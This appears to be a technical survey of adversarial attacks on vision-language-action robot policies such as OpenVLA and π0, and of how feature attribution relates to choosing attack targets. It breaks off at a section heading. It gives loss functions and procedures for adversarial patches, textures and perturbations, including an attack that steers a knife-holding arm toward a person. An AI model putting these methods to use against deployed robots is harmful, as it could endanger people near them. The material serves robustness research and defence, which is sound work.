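# Feature attribution and adversarial attacks on vision-language-action robot policies

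## Robot policies, adversarial inputs and feature attribution

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into robot movements. Developers usually build one by taking a vision-language model, which has learned from web data to produce text about images, and training it further on recordings of people steering robot arms. As with image classifiers, an attacker can make a VLA err by computing a change to the image, sometimes one too faint for a person to notice. Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributes to a network's output. Since 2025, researchers have combined the two on robots, using attribution scores to choose what to attack, to explain why an attack works or to build a defence.

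Feature attribution scores may not help an attacker much. How much a model relies on an input can differ from how much an attacker can gain by changing it, even in a model with only four inputs.

### From image and instruction to action

A policy is a function that chooses a robot's next action from its observations, and a vision-language-action (VLA) model is one kind of policy. Policies run in a closed loop. After the arm moves, the camera records a new image, and the policy computes the next action from that image. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the first frame to success or timeout.

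OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, has a fairly simple pipeline. As *OpenVLA* (2024) describes it, a vision encoder cuts the image into small squares and computes a vector for each one. (OpenVLA has two such encoders, SigLIP and DINOv2, and joins their outputs.) A small projector network then maps each vector into the space where a language model represents words. These mapped vectors are the image tokens. The language model, Llama 2, processes them in one sequence with the tokens of the instruction and produces the action. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the whole chain as a single formula, here with the parts spelled out:

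action = head( backbone( projector( encoder(x) ), tokens(c) ) )

where x is the image and c the instruction. Whoever controls x therefore controls the image tokens, and every later stage depends on those. Nor can the model check a doctored frame against earlier ones, since, as *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) points out, OpenVLA receives only the current image and the instruction at each step.

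The survey *Physical AI* (2026) sorts VLAs into two families by how they produce actions. OpenVLA belongs to the discrete family. One action consists of seven numbers, which *Discrete Diffusion VLA* (2025) lists as three for translation, three for rotation and one for the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 equal bins, leaving out the most extreme 1% of training values at either end. If sideways movements ran from −2 to +2 centimetres, say, each bin would be about 0.16 millimetres wide. The developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with these bins, so the language model emits a movement the way it would emit a word. Training minimises the usual next-token loss over the action tokens u₁ to u₇:

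loss = −Σᵢ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁, x, c)

A later variant, OpenVLA-OFT, predicts the whole action in one pass and can output the numbers directly, without bins.

π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, belongs to the continuous family and uses a technique called flow matching. Its input o holds two or three camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, and its output A is a chunk of 50 future actions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, take a recorded chunk, blend it with random noise z, and train a network v to predict the direction from the noise to the actions:

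loss = ‖ v(Aτ, o) − (A − z) ‖², where Aτ = τA + (1 − τ)z

At run time the model starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the predicted direction, to reach a usable action chunk (τ = 1). Black and colleagues give the target as z − A, which has the wrong sign for that procedure. *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), which presents an attack on this family of models, gives it as A − z.

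### LIBERO and two ways of counting failures

Researchers test many attacks on VLAs in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark for robot arms. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark's 130 tasks to study how a robot learns one task after another. Work on VLAs mostly uses four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their positions. Object varies the thing to pick up. Goal keeps the objects and layout fixed and varies what to do with them. Long contains tasks with more steps. The simulator ends a rollout and counts it as a success when every condition on a list holds, for example that the bowl is on the plate.

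Policies fail at these tasks even without an attack. *OpenVLA* fine-tuned its model separately on each suite and ran 1,500 trials per suite. The model succeeded in 84.7% of trials on Spatial, 88.4% on Object, 79.2% on Goal and 53.7% on Long, an average of 76.5%. Its failure rate on unaltered images, the share of rollouts that do not complete the task, is therefore 23.5% on average and 46.3% on Long.

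Attack success rate is a slipperier measure, because papers define it differently. Some count every failure under attack. Tae and Lee count relative to clean performance:

attack success rate = (clean success − success under attack) / clean success

If an attack halves OpenVLA's success rate on Long, from 53.7% to about 26.9%, the failure rate is 73%, but the attack success rate by this formula is 50%. An attack with no effect would leave the failure rate at 46.3% and have an attack success rate of zero. The formula compares two totals rather than outcomes of individual rollouts, so the result can be negative. Tae and Lee tested a patch made for π0 on its successor, π0.5, and got −2.2% on Long, meaning that the robot did slightly better with the patch than without it.

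An attack's effect also depends on how often the victim model fails without it. The π0 version in Tae and Lee's tests solved 95% of tasks without an attack, so a 25% failure rate under attack would be a real effect. The same rate would show almost no effect on OpenVLA, which already fails about that often.

### Adversarial examples and patches

An adversarial example for an image classifier is an altered image x + δ that the network mislabels, although a person would see no reason to change the label. The attacker usually keeps δ small by changing no pixel by more than a limit ε, which makes δ a bounded perturbation. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common limit is 8/255, or about 3% of the range.

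The attacker finds δ by running training in reverse. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L; the attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, does this in one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and pulls the result back inside the limit after each one:

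δ ← clip( δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ)), −ε, +ε )

An adversarial patch relaxes one restriction and tightens another. Its pixels may take any value, but they must stay within a small region, which a mask M marks with ones:

x̃ = (1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ δ

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. A patch is plainly visible, and an attacker can print it and leave it in the scene. The attacker can also make a universal patch by optimising it over many images so that it works without further computation.

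Tae and Lee optimised a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image from the robot's wrist camera, for 500 gradient steps using a pool of 696 frames. With the patch pasted over the gripper in simulation, π0 failed at nearly everything it had previously solved. The attack success rate averaged 99.8% over the four suites, compared with 3.7% for a random patch of the same size. Covering 2% of the image therefore does little harm, and the damage comes from the optimised pattern. They also tried keeping the patch within ε of a plain grey square. The attack success rate was at most 8.2% for ε up to 0.05, but rose to 97% at 0.1.

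All of this was white-box: the attacker knew the model's weights and could compute gradients through it. A gray-box attacker knows part of the model, such as a vision encoder taken from a public release, and a black-box attacker knows none of the internals. An attacker without access to the internals can query the victim model repeatedly, or can optimise an attack on a different model and hope it also works on the victim, which is called transfer. Tae and Lee's patch hardly transfers. At the larger size, 64 by 64 pixels, a patch optimised on π0 reached only 8.9% on π0.5.

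A policy, unlike a classifier, has no label to flip, so the attacker must also decide which change in its output to aim for.

### Methods of feature attribution

Every attribution method explains a number F(x), such as the score of a class, the probability of an action token, or how far the arm moves to the left. Most methods also need a baseline b, such as a black image or an average image, to represent the absence of a feature.

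The cheapest score is the gradient, ∂F/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i moves a little. Gradients are local. Where the function has flattened out they are close to zero, even for a feature without which the output would collapse. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + t(x − b))/∂xᵢ dt

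The scores then add up to F(x) − F(b).

Transformers, the architecture behind VLAs, offer another candidate at almost no cost. At each layer, token i collects information from the other tokens in proportion to attention weights, which the network computes from a query vector q for the receiving token and a key vector k for each source:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. Overlaying the image tokens' weights on the picture gives an attention map. People often read this as a map of what matters, but only an intervention can show whether a heavily weighted region causes the output.

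Occlusion is such an intervention. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the difference:

Oᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ set to bᵢ)

Its weak spot is redundancy. If two cameras both show the bowl and either view is enough, then hiding one changes nothing, hiding the other changes nothing, and both score zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, handle this by adding feature i to every possible subset S of the other features and averaging the gain:

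φᵢ = Σ_S ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of features and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are present. The two cameras now get half the credit each. Since n features have 2ⁿ subsets, anyone using the method on images has to estimate from a sample. Nothing restricts v to the output of a network, either. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, let it be the robot's success at the task and estimate the values from 128 random orderings of the inputs.

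Activation patching applies the same idea inside the network. The researcher runs the model on a clean input x and a corrupted one x̃, then repeats the corrupted run with one internal activation h overwritten by its clean value:

Pₕ = F(x̃ with h set to h(x)) − F(x̃)

If the output recovers, that activation carries what the corruption destroyed. Each activation costs a separate run, so researchers often use a gradient approximation, known as attribution patching:

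Pₕ ≈ (h(x) − h(x̃)) · ∂F/∂h, with the gradient taken at x̃

Attribution patching scores all activations with two forward passes and one backward pass. It has the same problems as other gradient-based methods, and its scores can be very inaccurate when the clean and corrupted activations are far apart.

Feature attribution methods often disagree. An attribution is faithful if it marks the features that influence the output, but in a trained network nobody knows beforehand which features those are. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand so that it counted pixels of chosen colours, which meant they knew exactly which pixels mattered. The standard methods still produced conflicting maps. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, found the right pixels but gave opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

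### Contribution and leverage

Even a perfectly faithful attribution may be the wrong guide for an attacker. As an illustration, take a model with four inputs, each between 0 and 1:

F(x) = 2·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 1·x3 + 0·x4, at x = (0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.7)

The output is 0.15. Suppose a positive output means one class and a negative output means the other, and the attacker wants to push the output below zero.

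| Feature | Gradient | Value | Contribution (occlusion to zero) | Largest change with ε = 0.1 | Largest decrease if the attacker may pick any value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| x3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

x3 contributes most to the output, followed closely by x2, with x1 well behind. But an attacker with a perturbation budget of 0.1 has the most effect by changing x1. Lowering x1 by 0.1 takes the output to −0.05 and flips the class. A change of the same size leaves the output at 0.05 if made to x3 and at 0.10 if made to x2.

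Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a zero baseline share this problem with occlusion, because the model is a plain sum and all three methods give the same contributions. The gradient alone does rank the features in the order this attacker needs, as expected, since FGSM and PGD are based on it.

In the last column, an attacker who can overwrite a feature completely, as a patch overwrites pixels, lowers the output most by changing x3 and next most by changing x2, the same order as the contributions. To raise the output, however, the attacker would do best to overwrite x1, which would add 1.8, far more than any other feature. The contributions also depend on the baseline. Occluding to 0.5 instead of zero gives −0.8, 0.2, 0 and 0, which moves x1 from third place to first. Whether an attribution map helps an attacker therefore depends on how the attacker can change the input, whether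 the aim is to raise or lower the output, and which baseline was chosen.

### Attribution in attacks on image classifiers

Attackers of classifiers have used attribution for about a decade. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues built an attack on a gradient-based saliency map and fooled a classifier by changing only around 4% of the input. A more recent attack uses Shapley values. Mollard, Becker and Röhrbein (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Computer Vision using SHAP Values*, compute a score φ for every pixel with SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. They noticed that pixels of middling brightness tend to score near zero, while very dark and very bright ones carry most of the influence. Their attack therefore picks out the dark and bright pixels with large scores. It moves those that support the current class towards the middle and those that oppose it further towards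 black or white. With k as a strength setting, the rule comes to this:

bright pixels: x′ = x − k·φ
dark pixels: x′ = x + k·φ

(The printed formula has |φ| where this one has φ. That would send every selected pixel to the middle, which does not fit their own description.)

Mollard and colleagues compared the SHAP attack with an iterative version of FGSM. The SHAP attack caused more misclassifications on animal faces (73% against 52%), handwritten digits (60% against 34%) and human faces (98% against 69%), but fewer on photographs of cats and dogs (89% against 98%). They attributed FGSM's poorer results to gradients becoming uninformative, a problem that SHAP scores avoid because they do not depend on the loss.

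That may be right, but the comparison is not enough to establish it. They matched the strength of the two attacks by eye, with no common limit on how much a pixel could change, so the SHAP attack may have made larger changes to the pixels that mattered most. They also did not apply changes of the same size to randomly chosen pixels, which would have isolated the effect of choosing pixels by their scores. FGSM did better on the one dataset with a large pretrained network, which has far more in common with a VLA than the networks used on the other three. The large network had more than 66 million parameters, and FGSM needed an ε of only 0.01. The others had between 76,000 and 450,000 parameters, and FGSM ran there at ε = 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255.

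*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) applies attribution to the attack itself. In one analysis, the "players" in the Shapley formula are the pixels of a finished perturbation, and v is how far they push the network from the true class towards the attacker's target. The scores divide the attack's total effect among its pixels and show which pixels work only in combination. More of these groups lay on the foreground object in networks trained on adversarial examples than in ordinary networks.

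Their other analysis comes closer to what an attacker would want to know. It divides the image into a grid and defines v as the size of the perturbation the attack needs when it can alter only certain cells. A cell scores highly if letting the attack alter it greatly reduces the perturbation needed. In the four-input example, these scores correspond to the ε = 0.1 column, not to the contributions. Wang and colleagues found that the important cells were much the same whether the attack limited the largest change to any pixel or the overall size of the perturbation, even though the two perturbations looked different. Running a separate attack for every subset of cells would take too much computation, so they estimated the scores from a sample of subsets.

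## Adversarial patches against OpenVLA, and how they differ from attacks on image classifiers

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2024; a different group from Wang, Lin and colleagues), describes one of the first patch attacks on a VLA. They made OpenVLA fail by placing a small coloured square in view of its camera. The attack relied on gradients alone, without attribution scores. Later papers use their patches as a baseline.

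The attack is white-box, but the attacker changes only the pixels inside the square, not the instruction, the model or the robot. The attacker starts with random pixels, pastes the square into recorded frames, rotates and shears it at random to imitate different viewing angles, and takes gradient steps on its pixels to produce a universal patch. For the LIBERO tests, Wang and colleagues chose a location by hand in each suite so that the patch would not cover the robot or the objects. Some later attacks use attention maps to choose the location.

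### Three objectives for a patch

An attack on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label. The same method works on OpenVLA if each of the 256 bins for an action number counts as a label, and Wang and colleagues kept this version as a baseline. But neighbouring bins produce almost the same movement. With bins 0.16 millimetres wide, an attacker could make the model choose the wrong bin in every frame and hardly move the arm off course. Wang and colleagues therefore designed three objectives based on the movement itself.

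The untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA) pushes each chosen action number towards whichever end of its range lies farther from the correct value. Picking the single most probable bin gives no useful gradient, so the loss uses an average of the bin values, weighted by the probabilities p that the model assigns to them:

soft actionᵢ = Σ_b p(b) · value(b)

loss_UADA = Σᵢ (soft actionᵢ − farthest endᵢ)²

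The attacker minimises this loss. Suppose the correct value lies 30% of the way along the range, so the target is the 100% end. Shifting probability from the correct bin to an adjacent one barely lowers the UADA loss. The classifier-style loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, so it changes by the same amount whether that probability moves to the adjacent bin or to the far end.

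The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three translation numbers as one arrow in space. If a is the correct movement and ã the movement under the patch, the attacker minimises

loss_UPA = α · cos(ã, a) + β / ‖ã − a‖

where α and β set the balance between the terms. The first term turns the arm away from its intended direction, and the second makes the two movements differ more in length or direction.

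In the targeted manipulation attack (TMA), the attacker picks a bin tᵢ for each chosen action number and makes the model more likely to output it:

loss_TMA = −Σᵢ log p(uᵢ = tᵢ | x̃, c)

Here x̃ is the image with the patch. Wang and colleagues used a target of zero, which for a translation means no movement along that axis. They mainly measured the failure rate, which is a weak test of a targeted attack because an arm can fail without doing what the attacker chose. But they also found that predicted actions came closer to the target as the patch grew from 3% to 10% of the image. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) pursues the same aim with natural-looking patches made by a diffusion model, and it also covers attackers who can see only the policy's outputs.

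### Results in simulation and on a robot

Wang and colleagues made one set of patches using the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned for LIBERO-Long and tested them on the versions fine-tuned for each of the four LIBERO suites. They made another set using the original OpenVLA and BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings from real robots. They call this the physical setup, although they tested both sets in the LIBERO simulator. The table gives results for attacks on the three action values that control translation. The deviation is the average error in the action as a share of the largest possible error.

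| Patch | Deviation (made on LIBERO-Long) | Failure rate, average of four suites (made on LIBERO-Long) | Failure rate on Object (made on real-robot data) | Failure rate on Goal (made on real-robot data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.5% | 11.6% | 20.8% |
| Random noise | – | 28.3% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| Classifier-style | 11.4% | 99.5% | 56.4% | 80.0% |
| UADA | 17.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
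| UPA | 14.5% | 89.7% | 57.0% | 57.2% |
| TMA | – | 100% | 83.6% | 74.4% |

For patches made on LIBERO-Long, the classifier-style attack already makes nearly every rollout fail, so a robot-specific objective can hardly raise the failure rate. UPA causes fewer failures than the classifier-style attack. UADA produces larger action errors, but these barely affect the failure rate.

UADA has a clearer advantage with patches made on real-robot data, where the attacked model differs more from the one used to make the patch. UADA still makes every rollout fail there, while a good share of rollouts succeed under the classifier-style patch. UPA again does no better than the classifier-style patch. Designing the loss around movement can therefore help a patch transfer to another model, but of the two untargeted designs, only UADA showed this benefit.

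Wang and colleagues also ran TMA on one action number at a time. With patches made on LIBERO-Long, holding any one of the three translations at zero gave a failure rate above 99%. Holding rotation about the x-axis at zero gave a rate of 67.6%, which they say is because many tasks do not need that rotation.

They then tested a UADA patch on a real UR10e arm with one fixed webcam, in 100 trials of grasping, placing and manipulating objects. They report an attack success rate above 43% in one passage and a 43% rise in the failure rate in another. These results would differ if the robot sometimes fails without a patch, as OpenVLA does in simulation.

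### EDPA: attacking the image tokens

UADA needs gradients through the whole of OpenVLA, and its loss only works for models that assign probabilities to bins. *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) avoids both requirements with an attack that doesn't use the model's actions. This embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA) changes the image tokens as much as possible and relies on that change to cause errors in the rest of the model. EDPA is a gray-box attack because the attacker needs the weights of the encoders but not those of the language model.

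Let p₁ to p_N be the image tokens of the clean frame, p′₁ to p′_N those of the patched frame, and w₁ to w_M the token vectors of the instruction. EDPA maximises a weighted sum of two losses:

loss_contrast = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(pᵢ, p′ⱼ)/τ) ]

loss_align = (1/NM) Σᵢ Σⱼ | cos(pᵢ, wⱼ) − cos(p′ᵢ, wⱼ) |

The contrast loss is high when a clean token resembles the patched tokens from other parts of the image more than it resembles its own patched version. τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. The alignment loss measures how much the patch changes the similarity between image tokens and words. Xu and colleagues gave the contrast loss 80% of the weight. Every image token counts equally in both losses, whether or not the action depends on it.

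EDPA made OpenVLA fail in every rollout on all four suites, slightly more often than UADA and UPA did in the same tests. With random patches, OpenVLA failed in about 47% of rollouts on average in these tests, compared with 28% in those by Wang and colleagues. One possible reason is that Xu and colleagues could not always keep patches from covering important objects.

EDPA was weaker on models with a wrist camera, raising the average failure rate from 2.8% to 64.8% on OpenVLA-OFT and from 14.7% to 46.1% on π0. For these models, Xu and colleagues pasted a separate patch into each camera's image because they could not work out how a single physical patch would look from both cameras as the arm moved. They call EDPA model-agnostic, but the term applies only to the method for making patches, since they made new patches for each model.

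As a defence, they also fine-tuned OpenVLA's vision encoder to produce the same tokens with a patch as without one. This cut the average failure rate under EDPA from 100% to about 66%. With random patches, the failure rate fell to about 27%, close to the rate on clean images. Under UADA, the defended model still failed in about 78% of rollouts.

### Patches that look like robot arms

Wang and colleagues noticed that some of their finished patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, although none of the three losses includes a term for this resemblance. They suggest that OpenVLA learned from a narrow range of robots filmed from a few camera positions, so its internal representations depend heavily on how those robots look. Optimising a patch for a strong effect would then produce something arm-like.

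Xu and colleagues saw the same resemblance in the patches from EDPA, UADA and UPA. Because EDPA's loss contains no actions, the resemblance in its patches must come from the encoders and the images. They attribute it to the vision encoder overfitting to the arm, which fills a large part of almost every training frame. They point out that EDPA patches for π0 look less like an arm, and that π0's robot training included wrist-camera images from the start, while OpenVLA was trained mostly on third-person images.

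They also cite π0's greater robustness as support, but this is weak evidence because Tae and Lee's patch, optimised on π0 itself, made the policy fail almost every time. π0 may resist general disturbance of its image tokens, but it has little defence against an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole model, including its action output.

Neither group tested whether the resemblance causes the failures. A simple test would be to paste in a photograph of a real joint at the same size and measure how often the robot fails. VLA-Hijack, a later attack, is based on the idea that these models rely on visual information about the robot's arm.

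### Actions and outcomes instead of labels

An attack on a classifier succeeds once the label changes, so an attacker can compare attacks by the smallest perturbation that crosses the class boundary, as in the four-input example, where the class flipped at zero. OpenVLA's action has seven parts, each of which can be wrong by any amount, and no fixed boundary in the action separates harmless errors from harmful ones. Moving a centimetre too far left may not matter while the arm crosses empty space, but the same error can make the gripper miss the rim of a bowl.

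This also affects attribution. An attribution map for a classifier usually explains the score of the predicted class, but for a policy, the researcher must first choose which part of the action to explain and in which frame. The pixels that lead the policy to move left may have little effect on whether it closes the gripper.

Most researchers therefore judge an attack by whether the robot completes the task. That measure treats an arm that stalls the same as one that swings across the table. *ANNIE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a stalled robot need not be unsafe, and takes its definition of a successful attack from ISO/TS 15066, a standard for robots that work near people. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if it brings a dangerous tool too close to a person, moves or releases an object unsafely, or causes a collision with something outside the task. An attack can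 therefore succeed even if the robot completes the task.

The attacker still needs a target action for each frame, and recorded frames don't include a wrong action to use as one. A fixed direction chosen at the start soon becomes outdated as the arm and the person move. Huang and colleagues trained a separate network, the attack leader, that takes the current images and outputs a direction and strength for the unwanted movement. They add this movement to the policy's own action and use PGD to find a bounded perturbation that makes the policy output the sum.

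The attack was tested on ACT and Baku, two policies with 10 to 100 million parameters, far smaller than OpenVLA. Over nine simulated tasks, it caused a safety violation in about 66% of runs with Baku and 50% with ACT. In a comparison of ways to choose the direction, random directions succeeded in 10% of runs, a fixed direction towards the person in 30%, and directions chosen by the attack leader in 50%. Updating the target as the scene changes thus accounts for a good part of the effect.

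They also had a real arm hold a knife, and in 4 of 10 trials it pointed towards a nearby person and approached. In those trials they computed the attack on recorded sequences and replayed the resulting movements, so the robot was not responding to new camera images. The trials therefore do not show whether it would have corrected itself in a closed loop.

### Errors in a feedback loop

A classifier handles each image separately, but a policy runs in a closed loop, where feedback can correct an error or prolong it. As an illustration, take an arm that closes 20% of its perceived distance to a goal at each step. If d is its true distance and e the error in what it perceives, then

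dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − 0.2 · (dₜ + eₜ)

Suppose an attack shifts the perceived position by a constant 3 cm. The arm stops when the perceived distance reaches zero, so it stays 3 cm from the goal. If the same error affects only one frame, after the arm has reached the goal, it moves the arm 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 cm away. Each later step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so after nine more steps the arm is within 0.1 cm of the goal again.

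If the attacker changes one frame in every three, the errors overlap and the arm ends up about 1 cm off on average, a third of the offset that a constant attack produces. Early errors fade before the end, so attacking late frames is more effective at putting the arm in the wrong place at the last step.

In one scenario with Baku, however, Huang and colleagues caused a violation in every run by attacking only about one frame in three, often near the beginning of the rollout and rarely near the end. Attacking every frame had the same result. Attacking every third frame caused violations less often, although it used about as many frames as the uneven schedule.

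Part of the mismatch may come from how they count success. A knife entering a forbidden zone once counts as a violation, even if the arm later corrects itself. Huang and colleagues give roughly a different explanation, that an early push might send the policy into a different movement, which it then continues on its own. They tested only one scenario and reported no test that concentrated on late frames, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

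Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested more directly whether errors fade. They ran OpenVLA-OFT in simulation with an EDPA patch in both camera views. Once the patch began to affect the actions, they left it in place for a set number of further action chunks, then removed it. The policy then continued from wherever the robot was, with clean images and the same number of steps left as in the comparison runs. Five chunks correspond to two seconds of movement.

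A robot might recover less often just because the patch caused large errors, or errors that stayed in the same direction. Wu and colleagues therefore ran two comparisons without a patch. They added errors of the same size as the patch's to the policy's actions, either in a new random direction for each chunk or in one random direction throughout. The table shows how often the policy went on to complete the task after five chunks.

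| Disturbance before removal | LIBERO-Long | LIBERO-Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 36.2% | 39.3% |
| Equal errors, one direction | 87.0% | 85.4% |
| Equal errors, changing direction | 89.9% | 93.3% |
| Random patch | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

Much as the example predicts, the policy usually recovers once the artificial errors stop, but it usually does not recover after the adversarial patch. Recovery became less likely the longer the patch stayed. On LIBERO-Long, 70.7% of rollouts recovered after one chunk, 64.9% after two and 36.2% after five.

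The arm in the example responds the same way wherever it is. A learned policy may respond the same way only in states that resemble its training data, and an optimised patch could be good at pushing it out of those states. This would fit the results, but Wu and colleagues say they have not identified the mechanism. Their comparison runs matched the patch's errors in size and in how long they kept the same direction, but the direction was random. A patch that always disturbs the most sensitive part of the action, such as the gripper, could do more harm with errors of equal size.

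"Persistent" also has a limited meaning here. No object left the workspace, and every failed rollout ended because the robot ran out of steps, so it might have finished some of the tasks with more time.

Delaying a defence by a few seconds can make it much less effective. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the policy to act correctly despite the patch and switched to this version partway through an attack. On LIBERO-Long, the policy completed 47.4% of rollouts when they switched after one chunk and 20.5% when they switched after five, compared with 7.7% without the defence. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, which includes no special training on states reached under attack, did about as well. Wu and colleagues chose the switching times themselves, so a working defence would also have to detect the attack that quickly.

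### Moving viewpoints and several cameras

A printed patch appears at different sizes and angles as the robot, the object or the camera moves, while a patch pasted at fixed image coordinates does not change. In *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), changing the camera angle cut the failure rate under a flat patch from 100% to 67.4%, and rotating objects cut it to 63.4%.

Chen and colleagues put the adversarial pattern on the surface of the object the robot has to handle. LIBERO's simulator cannot compute how changes in the object's colours affect the policy's output, so they render the object in a separate differentiable renderer, match its position and lighting to the simulator's, and insert it into the simulator's image. This lets them compute gradients from the action back to the colours on the object's surface. They optimise the pattern over several viewpoints at once, with random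 changes of pose, distance, brightness and blur.

These textures raised the average failure rate from 24.1% to 88.1% on OpenVLA, from 4.6% to 71.8% on π0 and from 2.8% to 69.3% on π0.5. Plain colours and random noise served as controls, because repainting an object could confuse a policy without any optimisation. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA failed in at most 24.6% of rollouts with these controls, compared with 95.8% with the optimised texture. The failure rate with the optimised texture stayed above 80% when the camera angle changed or the object was moved or rotated. On a real robot with 3D-printed objects, it was about 67%, against 41–51% for flat patches and 50–57% for flat patches made with the same random changes.

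The textures also transfer between models better than Tae and Lee's patch. Textures made on π0 caused π0.5 to fail in 49–58% of rollouts. One plausible reason is that Chen and colleagues give each vertex of the object's surface one colour and blend the colours between vertices, which rules out fine detail tuned to a single model.

Their attack also assigns an importance to each frame. They run the images through a separate pretrained encoder, measure how quickly its features change and whether that speed itself changes, and take the larger of the two as the score sₜ. The weight of frame t in the loss is then

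wₜ = exp(sₜ/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)

with τ here setting how strongly the weights favour high-scoring frames. In one example trajectory, the frame at which the gripper grasps the object has a weight of 0.90 and the first frame 0.20. On OpenVLA this weighting gave a failure rate of 88.1%, compared with 82.1% for equal weights and 73.7% for random ones. The weights help, but equal weights already account for most of the attack's effect. Huang and colleagues favoured early frames and Chen and colleagues favour the grasp. Neither scoring rule measures how much harm comes from attacking a given frame on its own, so the two results do not settle which frames matter most.

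Policies also receive more kinds of input than a classifier, and some, like π0, use several cameras. If an attacker corrupts only one camera, the policy might rely on the others. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps by placing a textured ball with a radius of 3 cm in the workspace of a simulated two-armed robot with three cameras. The policies were π0 and RDT, another VLA that generates continuous actions.

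Their attack is black-box. They add a random pattern Δ of +1s and −1s, scaled by a small number c, to the texture P, run the robot, then subtract the pattern and run it again. The difference in the loss L gives a rough gradient for every pixel at once:

∇L ≈ [ L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ] / 2c · Δ

Since they only need the result of each run, they can include the task outcome directly in the loss. This had the largest effect of any term in the loss. In uncluttered scenes, the ball lowered RDT's success rate by 32.3 percentage points with the full loss and by 18.6 points without the task term.

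Over 13 tasks, the average drop was between 31.2 and 39.9 points, depending on the policy and the amount of clutter. The drop was 24.7 to 31.2 points when two cameras could see the ball and 14.3 to 18.6 points when only one could, so clean views from other cameras partly protect the policy. The ball did more damage when only the wrist cameras could see it than when only the overhead camera could. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the wrist views carry more of the information needed for the task. On a real robot, π0's success rate fell from 60.2% to 28.4% over five tasks.

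These figures compare the same workspace with and without the textured ball. Testing a plain ball of the same size would have shown how much of the drop comes from the texture. This control matters because these policies are easily disturbed without any attack. When Yang and colleagues added random objects and varied the lighting and materials, π0's success rate fell from about 75% to 35% with no ball present.

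## ADVLA: attention maps that choose which pixels to change

ADVLA, another attack on OpenVLA, changes each pixel of the camera image by at most 2 or 4 of its 255 brightness levels, whereas a patch or a textured ball is visible to anyone looking at the scene. It uses an attention map to choose which parts of the image to change. The ADVLA paper compares the attack with and without this guidance, so its results give some idea of how much attention maps help an attacker.

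### Moving the image tokens

ADVLA attacks OpenVLA's image tokens. If z(x) stands for all the image tokens of frame x, the attacker looks for a bounded perturbation δ that turns these vectors as far as possible from their clean directions, by minimising

loss_ADVLA = cos( z(x), z(x + δ) )

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. It ignores length, so doubling every token would not change it. The cosine is at its maximum on the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and an attack with this loss has to start from a small random perturbation. The attacker then takes PGD steps, and starts again when the camera delivers the next frame.

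ADVLA's loss has no action term. Like EDPA, ADVLA relies on the language model to turn distorted tokens into bad movements, and it cannot control which movements result.

ADVLA is a gray-box attack because it leaves out the language model, but the attacker still needs the encoder that the victim runs. Both of OpenVLA's encoders are public, but the victim runs fine-tuned versions of them. *OpenVLA* describes fine-tuning the encoders along with the rest of the model because policies with frozen encoders did much worse (46.7% success against 80.0% in one set of robot tests). ADVLA's attacker can download the fine-tuned weights only because OpenVLA's developers released them. Against a company's private model, the attacker would have to steal the weights or hope that an attack built on a related public model transfers. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*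 (2026) tests this kind of transfer by optimising a patch on Prismatic-7B, the public vision-language model from which OpenVLA was trained, and then applying it to OpenVLA.

### Three uses of an attention map

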